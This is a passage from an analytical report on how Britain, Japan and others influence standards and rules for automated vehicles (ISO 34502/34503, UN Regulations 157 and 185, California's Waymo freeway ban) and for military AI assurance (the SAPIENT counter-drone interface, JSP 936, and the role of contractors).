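The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its sale in the EU and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The omnibus also widened the enforcement role of the Commission's AI Office, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains.

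### Military systems

The Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a weapons maker does not have to meet these standards to sell to a European army. Armed forces may use them anyway. JTC 21's vice-chair, Patrick Bezombes, told Corporate Europe Observatory that armies lack the skills and resources to maintain complex AI standards of their own and will have to rely on civilian ones, mostly from JTC 21. The standards would then bind defence suppliers only if ministries wrote them into contracts.

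## Automated vehicles: Japanese and British methods in international rules

Harmonised standards are optional even for companies that have to obey the AI Act, but car makers in the EU, Britain and Japan need official approval for a new type of vehicle before they can sell it. Many of the approval rules come from regulations that governments negotiate at the United Nations in Geneva. Japan got its model of a careful human driver into one of those regulations. Japan and Britain each turned a national method for automated driving into an ISO standard.

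### Japan's scenarios and ISO 34502

Engineers can't test an automated car in every situation it might meet on a motorway, because there are too many combinations of speeds, distances and other drivers' mistakes. Japan proposed a way to choose the situations worth testing. *New International Standard Issued for the Scenario-Based Safety Evaluation Framework* (2022), an announcement from Japan's economy ministry (METI), sets out the steps.

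When engineers design a car to cope with vehicles cutting in front of it, they first set a safety target, such as doing better than a competent driver. They decide which speeds and distances to cover, and pick out the combinations that could cause a crash. Then they run tests and compare the results with the target. If the car falls short, they revise the design and start again.

To avoid missing a hazard, the engineers sort possible causes of danger by whether they affect how the system recognises its surroundings, judges what to do or operates the car. For example, low sun shining into a camera affects recognition, and a gust of wind that pushes the car sideways affects operation. METI presents this sorting as the distinctive part of Japan's proposal. It keeps the number of scenarios manageable, but it can still leave out a hazard that no engineer thought of.

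METI paid for SAKURA, the research project behind the method, according to SIP-adus, a Japanese government programme on automated driving. SAKURA collected traffic data and coordinated standards work with Japan's car makers and traffic safety institutes (METI, 2021). Japan then proposed ISO 34502 and led the drafting, in a working group that began five projects on driving scenarios in September 2018. ISO published the standard in November 2022.

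METI mentions collaboration with other countries but no specific change they made to the text. According to ISO, the finished standard offers guidance for limited-access highways, so it doesn't cover the city streets where robotaxis mostly operate. It also leaves out cyber security and misuse. Japan's car makers have kept revising their own version, JAMA's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026).

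### Britain's PAS 1883 and ISO 34503

An operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which an automated system is designed to work. The term comes from an American standard, SAE J3016, but engineers had no agreed way to describe such a domain. A manufacturer and a city council might have disagreed, for example, about what counted as the "light rain" a shuttle was said to handle.

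The Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, a British government unit, sponsored a BSI document called PAS 1883, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*. Khastgir (2020) wrote it at the University of Warwick, and its steering group included the Met Office, the insurer AXA XL, Oxfordshire County Council and the self-driving company Wayve. PAS 1883 is a "publicly available specification", which BSI can produce faster than a full British Standard and later offer as British input to an international one.

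PAS 1883 sorts conditions into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements, meaning things that move. A shuttle's domain might be minor roads in one district, in daylight, at up to 20 mph, among pedestrians and cyclists, with less than 2.5 millimetres of rain an hour. That domain would exclude motorways and downpours. PAS 1883 does not specify how well the shuttle must drive within its domain.

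Warwick's engineers also led the work on the ISO version, with partners in 12 countries including the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and Canada, according to HVM Catapult's *Foundational ISO standard for the safety of self-driving vehicles*. ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), the draft that went to enquiry ballot in July 2022, has the same three headings and repeats many British sentences almost word for word. PAS 1883 gives the example of a vehicle that may do 70 mph in dry weather and 40 mph in rain. The ISO draft keeps the numbers but changes the unit to kilometres per hour, which lowers both speeds by more than a third.

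More substantially, the draft added rules on the format of a definition, which PAS 1883 had left out, and regional examples from Canada and the United States. It also required developers to use the definition as an input to the tests in ISO 34502, which ties the British method to the Japanese one. PAS 1883 had called for "stakeholders", who could be councils or regulators as well as manufacturers, to develop and agree the definition. Under the ISO draft, the developer writes it, and the draft only advises the developer to check it before deployment against what the other stakeholders need.

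ISO published the standard in August 2023. BSI then rewrote PAS 1883 as a guide to the standard, again with support from the government unit, according to BSI's *Operational design domain implementation of BS ISO 34503:2023 guide* (2025).

Britain's authorship is therefore about as clear as it was for EN 304 223. ISO 34503's effect on manufacturers is harder to find. Connected Automated Driving's *New ISO standard for the safety of self-driving vehicles* (2023) says that EU rules on automated driving make the operational design domain central to safety assurance. But the EU adopted those rules a year before ISO published the standard, so they are evidence that the concept was already popular, not that the standard spread it.

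### How WP.29 makes technical text binding

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) belongs to the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), but countries from every continent take part. Under a 1958 treaty, countries that apply the same UN Regulation accept each other's approvals. For example, a manufacturer can submit a vehicle and its documents to the Dutch authorities, pass the tests and attach a plate marked E4 (the code for the Netherlands) to each car. If Britain and Japan apply the same regulation, they can't make the manufacturer repeat the tests.

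Small groups of specialists draft the text. It goes to a working party, which is GRVA for automated vehicles, and then to WP.29, where it needs four-fifths of the votes. If it passes, it takes effect about six months later unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object. ISO standards are not automatically included, so their supporters have to persuade the drafters to use them. In May 2023, experts from Japan and China presented ISO's work on test scenarios to GRVA, according to *ISO 34502:2022* (2023) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle rule-making.

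The United States, China and Canada are outside the 1958 treaty. They belong to a 1998 treaty under which WP.29 agrees on global technical regulations that each country may then put into its own law, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* explains. The 1998 treaty does not oblige countries to recognise each other's approvals. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, so they don't need government approval before a sale.

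### The careful driver in UN Regulation 157

Regulation 157 covers systems that drive a car along a motorway until they signal the person in the driver's seat to take over. Such a system must not cause a collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". To help authorities decide which collisions are preventable, an annex describes a simulated human driver who is competent and careful. The system should avoid any collision that this driver could have avoided.

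The UNECE regulation sets out the values for the simulated driver. The driver starts to notice a cut-in when the centre of the other car is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start slowing down, then brakes at up to 0.774 g (about 7.6 metres per second squared).

Suppose the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and the other car at 24 km/h, so the gap shrinks by 10 metres every second. The calculation is:

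- Delay: (0.4 + 0.75) seconds × 10 metres per second = 11.5 metres
- Braking: 10² ÷ (2 × 7.6) = 6.6 metres
- Total: about 18 metres

This leaves out the 0.6 seconds the brakes take to reach full force, which adds about 3 metres. If the other car starts to cut in 25 metres ahead, the simulated driver avoids it, so the automated car must too. At 15 metres, the simulated driver crashes, so the collision counts as unpreventable. The automated car can then hit the other car without failing the test, but it must still try to limit the harm.

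Each additional tenth of a second in the driver's delay adds a metre to the distance needed to avoid a crash. A computer that reacted in 0.2 seconds and braked just as hard would need less than 9 metres, so between 9 and 18 metres it could prevent a crash that counts as "unpreventable" under the human benchmark. The annex acknowledges that automated systems may be able to avoid some of these collisions, but it doesn't require them to.

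The annex is guidance, and the binding rule on cut-ins is a separate formula in the main text, based on the time left before the cars would touch if neither changed speed. The system must avoid the collision if this time is longer than the closing speed divided by 12, plus 0.35 seconds. At 10 metres per second, that is 1.18 seconds, or 11.8 metres. This distance is shorter than the careful driver's 18 metres because it is measured later, when the other car's front tyre is already 30 centimetres over the line. The rule also applies only if the sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before that, during which the gap shrinks by 7.2 metres. Measured from the start of that period, the limit is about 19 metres, so the two tests are almost equally strict.

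### Who proposed the driver, and who objected

Ciuffo, Mattas and Galassi (2020) report in *Safety assurance of automated driving systems* that Japan proposed the model in February 2020. They worked at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, and in their own simulations they too found the Japanese model and the binding formula roughly equivalent.

Ciuffo and colleagues liked how simple and transparent the model was, but objected that Japan had not properly validated it and that it did not account for technology that performs better than a human. The second objection matters because the model also determines which tests are fair. An authority that follows it won't test a car on a cut-in that the simulated driver could not have avoided.

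They compared the driver model with one from Mobileye, an Intel company, which calculates a safe distance from the physics of braking and treats a situation as dangerous once the car is closer than that. In their simulations, Mobileye's model classed far more cut-ins as preventable than the driver model did. They proposed excusing a collision only if both the driver model and a safe-distance model failed to avoid it.

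WP.29 kept the Japanese driver model and later added a European one, using software from the Joint Research Centre. The European model simulates a driver who can anticipate another vehicle cutting in and brake gently before it becomes an emergency. Under Regulation 157, authorities may use either model for guidance.

*Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* later tested both driver models against 38 real near-crashes in which another car had cut in. One model generally braked later than the human drivers and crashed in three cases where they had not. The other braked much earlier, possibly because it overreacted to small sideways movements. The sample is biased toward human drivers, since a near-crash is by definition a crash that was avoided. Even so, a benchmark for competent and careful driving should not do worse than ordinary drivers in the same situations.

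Britain worked on a different part of the regulation, the rules for changing lanes in an emergency stop. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a British expert was drafting these rules in 2020, when Japan, Canada and the United States did not support proposals in GRVA to raise the systems' original 60 km/h limit. The regulation now allows up to 130 km/h, but a car can exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes to reach a safer stopping place when the driver doesn't take over. Britain may not have written the final wording of this condition.

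### Driverless vehicles and the safety case

Regulation 157 can rely on a few numbers because motorways are simple. Its driver models cover three events: a car cuts in, a car ahead changes lanes and reveals an obstacle, or a car ahead brakes hard. A driverless taxi in a city also has to deal with cyclists, roadworks and children, and no existing formula covers all of these.

WP.29 adopted rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules consist of Regulation 185, under the 1958 treaty, and a global technical regulation for members of the 1998 treaty. Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). It should take effect in early 2027 on the 1958 treaty's usual timetable.

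Both require a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. A manufacturer might claim that its taxi won't hit a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van. It would have to break this down into smaller claims, such as how early the sensors detect the pedestrian and how fast the brakes respond, and support each one with evidence. The global regulation calls for evidence from simulations, test tracks and public roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Manufacturers must also have a safety management system and keep monitoring their vehicles after deployment.

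Japan co-chaired the group that drafted these rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told WP.29 in March 2026 that the rules rely more on the safety case, the management system and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. This is quite a change in approach for Japan, which had supplied the 0.4-second figure.

A safety case can address hazards that no formula covers, but it is harder to check. Any competent technician can repeat a cut-in test at 25 metres, but an approval authority needs engineers almost as good as the manufacturer's to find the weak point in several thousand pages of argument. Some of the countries that can grant approvals will struggle to hire such engineers, and cars that one country approves after a weak review can then be driven in many others.

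The ISO standards could help here, because a manufacturer can use the terms of ISO 34503 to describe where its vehicle will drive, and authorities can look for gaps between that description and the tests. This may be the best use of the British text, though manufacturers can still choose another format. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) calls the UN rules a beginning rather than definitive validation of the technology.

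### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also uses a human benchmark. It requires the government to write a statement of safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The statement was still a draft in September 2026, when the industry association ITS UK published its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). ITS UK supported the draft, whose subjects include traffic rules, hazards, vulnerable road users and "operating within defined limits" (the operational design domain).

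The British benchmark is higher than the average driver's standard, because averages include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It is also harder to measure, since accident statistics cover all drivers and nobody collects separate figures for the careful and competent ones. Regulation 157 avoids this problem by simulating such a driver, but only for its three motorway events. Britain would need similar simulations for roundabouts and zebra crossings, or would have to leave the judgement to officials.

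Ciuffo and colleagues describe an alternative that industry proposed for the UN rules. Engineers adjust a simulated driver until it crashes about as often as real people do on German motorways, and an automated system passes if it crashes less often. A big advantage is that regulators could later check the result against real accidents. But a system could pass while making mistakes that no careful person would make, as long as it crashed less in other situations.

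In Britain too, vehicle approval is not enough for a driverless service that resembles a taxi. The service also needs consent from the local licensing authority, which in the capital is Transport for London. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) discusses the criteria for consent. They include congestion and accessibility, on which even a vehicle with a perfect safety case could do badly, and how the vehicles interact with emergency services.

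### California restricts Waymo without these standards

The largest driverless fleets run in the United States and China, where Regulation 185 doesn't apply, so for now the most experienced operators answer mainly to other authorities. Both countries could copy the parallel global regulation into national law, but neither has to.

In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo, the American robotaxi company, from the state's freeways. Three of its cars had driven into a construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Highway 280. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the DMV gave as its reason that Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo replied that the incidents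 near the construction site had caused no injuries or collisions.

The DMV restricted Waymo's deployment permit on 11 November (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The restriction stays until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Within a week, Waymo had also stopped driving on freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the areas affected.

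This is much stronger evidence of leverage over safety than exists so far for ISO 34502 or ISO 34503. The DMV identified a dangerous behaviour, and the operator stopped driving where it had occurred. The DMV needed only a permit it could change and reports of what the cars had done, not an ISO certificate or UN approval.

Regulation 157's careful driver model would not have revealed the fault either, since driving into a closed work zone isn't one of the three events it covers. The regulation's main text does require a car to stop for a blocked lane and to respond to enforcement vehicles. In the terms of PAS 1883, the DMV removed motorways from Waymo's operational design domain.

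California's method worked only after cars had repeatedly entered places where people might have been working on the road. Scenario tests might have found the problem earlier if they had included enough construction sites, which PAS 1883 would classify under "temporary road structures".

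## Defence: a counter-drone standard, military AI assurance and the role of contractors

Defence ministries are the main customers for military autonomous systems, so they can press manufacturers to adopt a standard by writing it into their tenders. Britain's Ministry of Defence (MOD) has done this with SAPIENT, an interface for networks of sensors that it uses mainly against drones. SAPIENT began in a British government laboratory, and NATO plans to base a recommendation on it.

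### What SAPIENT standardises

An airbase usually needs more than one kind of sensor to detect small drones. Radar works in the dark but can mistake a bird for a drone. A camera can often tell them apart, but is little use in fog. If the sensors come from different manufacturers, each may report in its own format, and engineers have to write software to connect them to the base's control system.

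SAPIENT (Sensing for Asset Protection with Integrated Electronic Networked Technology) gives counter-drone sensors a common message format. Each sensor analyses its own data, often with AI, and sends a short message about what it has detected instead of raw video. Software called a fusion node combines the messages, tracks the object and alerts an operator. It can also send tasks back to the sensors. sUAS News' *From UK prototype to Nato standard* (2026) describes one such task, a "look at" message that makes a camera interrupt its scan, inspect a location and then resume. The format also covers effectors, the equipment that stops the drone, such as jammers.

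The standard defines the structure and content of these messages. It doesn't specify which sensors to use or how to transmit and secure the messages (BSI, 2023). It also leaves the inner workings of each product to its maker, so a company can join the network without revealing its algorithms.

### From a British laboratory to a NATO summit

The MOD's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) developed SAPIENT with Innovate UK, a public innovation agency. The early prototypes guarded bases against people and vehicles. Durham University built a thermal camera that could report whether someone was walking, crawling or digging, and the British defence contractor QinetiQ integrated cameras that turned towards whatever the other sensors had found.

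By 2019 the MOD had specified SAPIENT in its strategy against small drones, according to the government's *SAPIENT autonomous sensor system* (2024). NATO tested it in November 2021 at an exercise in the Netherlands to see whether counter-drone products from different companies could work together. SAPIENT enabled more than 70 connections between counter-drone and command systems, and linked 17 sensor modules to 7 decision modules (the earlier name for fusion nodes). Some of these products connected without any integration work, according to a government news story, *NATO trials Dstl standard for counter-drone systems*.

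The benefit of a common format grows with the number of products. If every pairing needed its own software, 17 sensor modules and 7 decision modules could require 119 connectors. With a common format, each of the 24 products needs only one. At the next exercise, in September 2022, 31 sensor modules connected to 13 decision modules, which could have required 403 connectors without the common format instead of 44.

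BSI published the interface in July 2023 as BSI Flex 335, a free download. A Flex standard goes through open consultation, but BSI can issue a new version within weeks. *New milestone as BSI publishes updated SAPIENT standard* (2024) reports that Dstl wrote the second version and UK Strategic Command, which then ran the MOD's shared military capabilities, sponsored it. The second version covers sensors on moving platforms and lets networks report to one another in a hierarchy, as military units do. Dstl also runs the committee that works through technical changes before publication. Britain's authorship is therefore as clear as it was for EN 304 223, the European standard on AI security, and Dstl didn't need any other country's vote.

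Dutch forces used SAPIENT-compliant equipment to protect the 2025 NATO summit in The Hague. Unmanned Airspace's *SAPIENT helps intercept drones at NATO summit* dates the summit to 24 and 25 June, while Dstl's guidance page, *SAPIENT networked autonomous sensing*, puts it in July. In October 2025, the British government said the forces had neutralised numerous unauthorised drones and credited SAPIENT with coordinating the different systems. This is good evidence that an ally trusted the interface in a real operation, but weaker evidence of its performance, because the published account doesn't include the number of drones that got through, the number of false alarms or a comparison with the same equipment using another interface.

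NATO intends to base a "standard recommendation" for counter-drone systems on SAPIENT. Recommendations are optional, so each ally would decide whether to include SAPIENT in its contracts. A NATO standardisation agreement, by contrast, commits the countries that ratify it.

### How firm is the British purchase mandate?

The Ministry of Defence (MOD) stated in *Applications are invited for the assessment of C-UAS (Counter-Drone) SAPIENT C2 Systems* (October 2022) that it intended defence counter-drone systems to use SAPIENT. The notice invited companies to submit control systems to the MOD's Rapid Innovation Cell, which tests commercial products and keeps a database of them for the armed forces. Only companies with a SAPIENT interface could enter that round of tests, and each control system had to receive and display data from two different sensors and send a valid task to one effector.

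The MOD has not applied the requirement everywhere. Janes reports that a £1 million competition for sensor-management software required products to connect through SAPIENT. In a larger 2026 competition for a vehicle-mounted system to protect troops from drones, bidders repeatedly asked which standards they had to follow. One thought the key requirements included SAPIENT and three other standards. The organisers replied that they would not specify any at that stage, according to UK Defence Innovation's *Project PANOPTES* (2026). For systems to counter drones around prisons, the government told bidders that SAPIENT was only one way to connect with other systems and that a standalone product was also acceptable, according to *Countering illegal use of UAS around prisons and sensitive sites*.

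Like other interface standards, SAPIENT can spread without a firm mandate. Dstl reports that many suppliers adopted it after the 2021 trial. The MOD's promise to buy probably helped a lot, because a common format is worth little to a company until a customer uses it.

### Does a common format make the equipment safer?

Dstl has released free software that checks whether a product's messages comply with the SAPIENT standard, BSI Flex 335. The software can detect a missing field but not a misidentified object, so if a camera mistakes a gull for a drone, its report can still pass if the message is correctly formatted. The Rapid Innovation Cell tests how well products work, but it does so as part of the MOD's own trials, not under BSI Flex 335.

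Dstl argues that AI in individual sensors produces errors and false alarms, and that combining several types of sensor helps to correct them. Simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose a radar and a camera each wrongly report 5 per cent of birds as drones, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the fusion node raises an alert only when both report a drone, it will wrongly report 0.25 per cent of birds. If 1,000 birds fly past in a day, the operator gets two or three false alarms instead of 50.

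Requiring a detection from both sensors reduces false alarms, but it also means the system misses more drones. If each sensor detects 90 per cent of real drones, both will detect the same drone only 81 per cent of the time, so the system misses 19 drones in every 100 instead of 10.

| Rule for raising an alert | Drones detected, out of 100 | False alarms, out of 1,000 birds |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 90 | 50 |
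| Both sensors agree | 81 | 2.5 |
| Either sensor reports a drone | 99 | 97.5 |

Good fusion software can do better than either of these simple rules, for instance by checking again with the camera. But it still has to balance missed drones against false alarms, and BSI Flex 335 doesn't set a limit for either. The improvement is also smaller if the sensors tend to make the same mistakes, as two cameras might if their makers trained them on the same images.

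A common interface also helps with safety by making it easier to replace a bad sensor. If the camera keeps mistaking gulls for drones, the base can buy a better one without rebuilding the network. But when a system with parts from several suppliers fails, it may be harder to work out who is responsible, because the camera's maker and the fusion software company can blame each other's products. Dstl accepts that buying a whole system from one supplier can have advantages, including for assurance.

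SAPIENT can also reduce the time people have to catch an error. One of its selling points is that the network can respond "at machine speed" by assigning sensors and effectors automatically. That is useful against a swarm, and tired operators miss things too. But the organisers of the 2026 competition for protecting troops expected that defeating several drones at once would probably need a human "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene, instead of one "in the loop", who approves each action. A wrong classification matters more with a human on the loop, because the system may act on it before the supervisor notices.

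NATO's new counter-drone marketplace comes closer to setting a level of performance. It opened on 5 November 2026 with 16 systems from five companies, and lets allied forces choose from products that have already passed tests for a particular use (Cazalet, 2026, *Procurement in one day*). One of its four scenarios is protecting a convoy up to 300 metres long that moves at up to 50 km/h. NATO and its agency did not name the 16 products when they announced the marketplace, so their announcements don't show how many use SAPIENT. Allies aim to spend $40 billion on counter-drone systems by 2031, so companies have a strong reason to pass the marketplace's tests. A country that wants safer counter-drone systems may therefore gain more from writing those tests than from writing the message format.

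### JSP 936: the MOD's rules for dependable AI

The Ministry of Defence (MOD) deals with the quality of an AI system's judgement in a separate document, JSP 936, the public part of which is *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). It covers nearly all the AI that the MOD develops or buys, from target recognition to language models for human resources, but excludes uses such as predictive text on phones and low-risk office tools. It uses "must" for compulsory actions, where an ISO standard would use "shall". The rules are directed at MOD staff, who have to pass the relevant ones on to suppliers through contracts.

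An MOD team that wants to buy an AI camera to identify drones over an airbase must first work out who the camera could affect, including the crew of a light aircraft that strays too close, and assess the ethical risk. The risk is rated minor, moderate, major, severe or critical. The organisation buying the camera can approve a minor or moderate risk itself. A major risk goes to a body that oversees the whole of defence, and a critical one goes to the MOD's second most senior civil servant or, in exceptional cases, to ministers.

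The rating is for residual risk, the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. If the team assumes that an operator will catch every misidentified aircraft, it may rate the camera as a moderate risk and keep the decision within its own organisation. Another team that expects a tired operator to miss some might rate the same camera as severe. The rating depends heavily on evidence about the safeguards, and teams may not have much of it when a project begins.

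Each major part of the MOD, such as the Army or the Navy, must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who makes sure that its AI projects have appropriate assurance. Each part's executive board must also send an annual statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence, to the MOD's second most senior civil servant. According to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*, every major part has now appointed an officer. The appointments make it clearer whom to ask about a bad system, but they don't show whether any officer has stopped one.

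### What counts as evidence

Under JSP 936, the team must define the camera's operational design domain, as engineers do for a driverless car. If the manufacturer designed the camera for civilian airports, the team has to find out how a military base differs. For example, an enemy might paint a drone to look like a bird, which the manufacturer probably did not test for.

The team also has to set performance targets and show that the camera meets them, with more confidence where failure would be more serious. It must keep the data for training, testing and final verification separate, so that the final check uses data that played no part in developing the camera. Testing must cover the whole operational design domain, including its edges, and the team must show that the camera behaves safely outside it. After an update, the team must test the old abilities as well as the new ones, because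 a model that learns to recognise a new drone can get worse at recognising an old one.

These requirements are much more demanding than a check of message formats, but they set no pass mark. JSP 936 deliberately provides no scale of dependability because it covers everything from weapons to office software. If the camera replaces a human lookout, the team may argue that it only has to be as safe as the lookout was. That human standard would be hard to measure, like Britain's benchmark for driverless cars.

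High confidence can also take a lot of testing. To be 95 per cent confident that the camera misses fewer than 1 per cent of drones, the team would need about 300 independent test flights without a miss. The same confidence for night, rain and fog separately would take about 900 in total. Simulation can reduce the number of real flights, but then someone has to show that the simulated fog resembles real fog.

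Two provisions could directly affect safety. If the MOD cannot assure a system well enough for the risk involved, it must not adopt AI for that purpose. If a system in use behaves outside acceptable limits, the MOD must take it out of service until someone at the right level has reviewed it. A documented case of the MOD applying either provision would be better evidence of leverage over safety than appointments are.

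The MOD admits that it can't yet meet all its own requirements. In a cover note, it calls the directive an "aiming point or ideal end state" and asks teams that fall short to understand the risk and plan a route to compliance. Teams can also adapt requirements that don't suit a particular kind of AI, provided they assess and manage the extra risk. *Supporting Resources*, a page for a research project with Dstl, says that the second part of JSP 936, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not available to the public. This is one reason outsiders have trouble judging how strictly teams apply the rules.

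### Getting the rules into contracts

*Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, finds that important parts of JSP 936 have not yet become contract terms. The directive requires monitoring after delivery, for example, but the MOD's standard conditions on intellectual property were written for patents, designs and technical documents. They don't properly cover training data or model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves.

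Six months after the camera is delivered, an enemy might start using a drone with an unfamiliar shape. The MOD could discover through monitoring that the camera was missing the drone, but without rights to the model and its data, it would have to wait for the manufacturer to fix the problem and pay whatever the manufacturer charged.

CSIS also doubts that the MOD has enough buyers with the technical knowledge to judge AI. A new fast lane for buying software and AI is meant to take three months. Contracts worth more than £20 million used to take the MOD an average of six and a half years. Slow procurement is also a safety risk, since soldiers go without useful equipment. But three months is little time to gather evidence on a new system, and buyers may come to depend on whatever tests the supplier has already done.

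The MOD has begun to build its own way of comparing products, the AI Model Arena, which tests suppliers' models on defence tasks with varied and hostile inputs instead of a fixed public benchmark. CSIS recommends making this pilot permanent and linking its results to monitoring after purchase. Even then, the Arena would test the model more than the whole weapon or vehicle, and a model that identifies drones well on a server may do worse on a shaking truck.

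### Who should do the testing?

Britain's defence and security organisations already answer this question in different ways. For *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (2026), Karner, Knack and colleagues interviewed 15 people from government and industry and reviewed official guidance between August and October 2025. The study came from CETaS, the security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI.

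One intelligence organisation said it does most of its assurance itself and uses outside tools only for specialised tests. It started early, when there were few outside firms to hire. The police sent their live facial recognition system to the National Physical Laboratory for tests of accuracy and bias, and the laboratory subcontracted a private company. Defence uses both in-house and outside assurance. Interviewees saw "pockets of excellence" in its testing of military equipment generally, but described its ability to assure AI as "nascent". Several called outside help critical because the MOD lacks the staff and facilities to do everything itself.

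An in-house assurance team knows the operation and can see secret data, but it takes years to build and may not share what it learns. An outside company can start sooner, but often can't see the training data or learn exactly how the armed forces will use the system. Buyers also struggle to tell good assurance companies from bad ones because there is no established certification for them. Britain's civilian assurance market has the same problem.

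One government interviewee proposed that the government set the criteria and thresholds, contractors build and assure systems to meet them, and the government then validate the results with its own or third-party tests. For example, the MOD might require the airbase camera to detect 95 per cent of specified drones at one kilometre, with no more than two false alarms a day. The manufacturer would run hundreds of test flights, and the MOD would repeat a sample of them, choosing the drones and weather conditions itself.

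This would set a numerical minimum for product performance, which SAPIENT and JSP 936 both leave open. It would also keep the most important decision with a public body. But the MOD would need people who can choose a sensible threshold and notice when a contractor's tests are too easy, and it is short of people with these skills. If it relied on the leading suppliers to say what was achievable, it could set thresholds that their existing products already met.

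The proposal came from one person, and 15 interviews are too few to show how common any opinion is. The study also aimed to help the assurance market grow. Some interviewees sell to that market, so their enthusiasm for outside testing deserves some caution, though government interviewees supported it too. Others in government disliked leaving too much to companies, and one said that an assurance process with all development "outside of Crown control" would not be trustworthy.

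### What contractors contribute, and what they want

Contractors take part at nearly every stage. Anyone can join Dstl's SAPIENT committee, but members get no funding, which favours large contractors, as it does on civilian committees. Companies then build products to the interface, and what they learn from connecting those products can inform its next version.

They also run the places where the MOD tests equipment. QinetiQ carries out testing and evaluation at 16 MOD sites and won a £1.5 billion contract for such work in May 2025, according to sources cited by Karner and colleagues. Its ranges and staff would be very expensive for the MOD to replace. In 2022, companies that wanted the Rapid Innovation Cell to test their SAPIENT control systems had to send enquiries to a QinetiQ email address, although QinetiQ had built part of an early SAPIENT network. There is no evidence that QinetiQ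 favoured its own products, but a competitor could reasonably ask who sees its test results and whether those people also design competing products.

Contractors also try to influence policy. QinetiQ published a paper on trust in military AI with RUSI, a London defence think tank, according to Shephard Media's *Armies need to build more trust in AI, experts say*. In an August 2026 white paper, Thales (2026), the French defence company with a large British business, advised the MOD on how to organise its AI. Its recommendations include realistic evaluation, safety cases and criteria for accepting a system into service. These are sensible safety measures, but they are easier to carry out for a company like Thales, which has long experience of military procurement, than for a small AI firm that has never written a safety case.

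The MOD needs this knowledge. A radar manufacturer knows how rain affects its product, which parts fail after a month in the desert and which targets the software misidentifies. Officials who wrote a test without its help might leave out the conditions most likely to cause an accident. But the manufacturer would also profit if the test were held in dry weather, or if it required a minimum range that only its radar could reach.

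Companies' interests also differ. A small sensor company benefits from SAPIENT because it can connect to a larger system without the owner's permission. A contractor that sells complete systems may prefer its own interface, which makes it harder for the customer to switch suppliers. The MOD's ten largest suppliers receive 39 per cent of its procurement budget, according to CSIS, so companies that could lose from open interfaces are well placed to argue against them.

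Contractors are probably best used to identify how systems fail, while officials choose the pass mark and keep some of the test cases secret. JSP 936 already helps with keeping test cases secret, since it requires separate verification data, which it defines as data for an independent team. The MOD would still need some independent experts. *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance*, an article on the site of the technology industry association techUK, points out that a government that cannot work out for itself how a system fails has to rely on the vendor.

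### Trials and partnerships with allies

Britain shares some of this testing with Australia and the United States under AUKUS, the three countries' defence partnership. They held their first trial of AI and autonomy in Britain in April 2023. In TORVICE, a later trial in Australia, American and British robotic vehicles went on missions such as scouting a route while Australian teams attacked them with electronic warfare and lasers and interfered with their satellite navigation. The aim was to find and fix weaknesses, according to the British government's *AUKUS trial advances AI and autonomy collaboration* (2024).

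Trials like this are a promising way for a middle power to influence trustworthy autonomy, because they can show clearly whether a vehicle can navigate under jamming. The government has said the results will make AUKUS systems more resilient, but its account of the trial includes no failure rates or design changes. If the three countries agreed on a repeatable jamming test, with a fixed signal strength and distance, it could become a test-method standard for others to use. Secrecy makes this difficult, because an enemy could use a published test to work out which attacks the vehicles had not faced.

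On 22 September 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced a partnership on AI and autonomy with the United States. According to Cole and Wilkinson's *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026), it aims to help the two countries' forces work together, use AI for defence and protect critical infrastructure. A month earlier, he had signed an agreement with Ukraine that lets Britain train military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data. That data could also make British tests more realistic, though British forces might fight in places unlike Ukraine.

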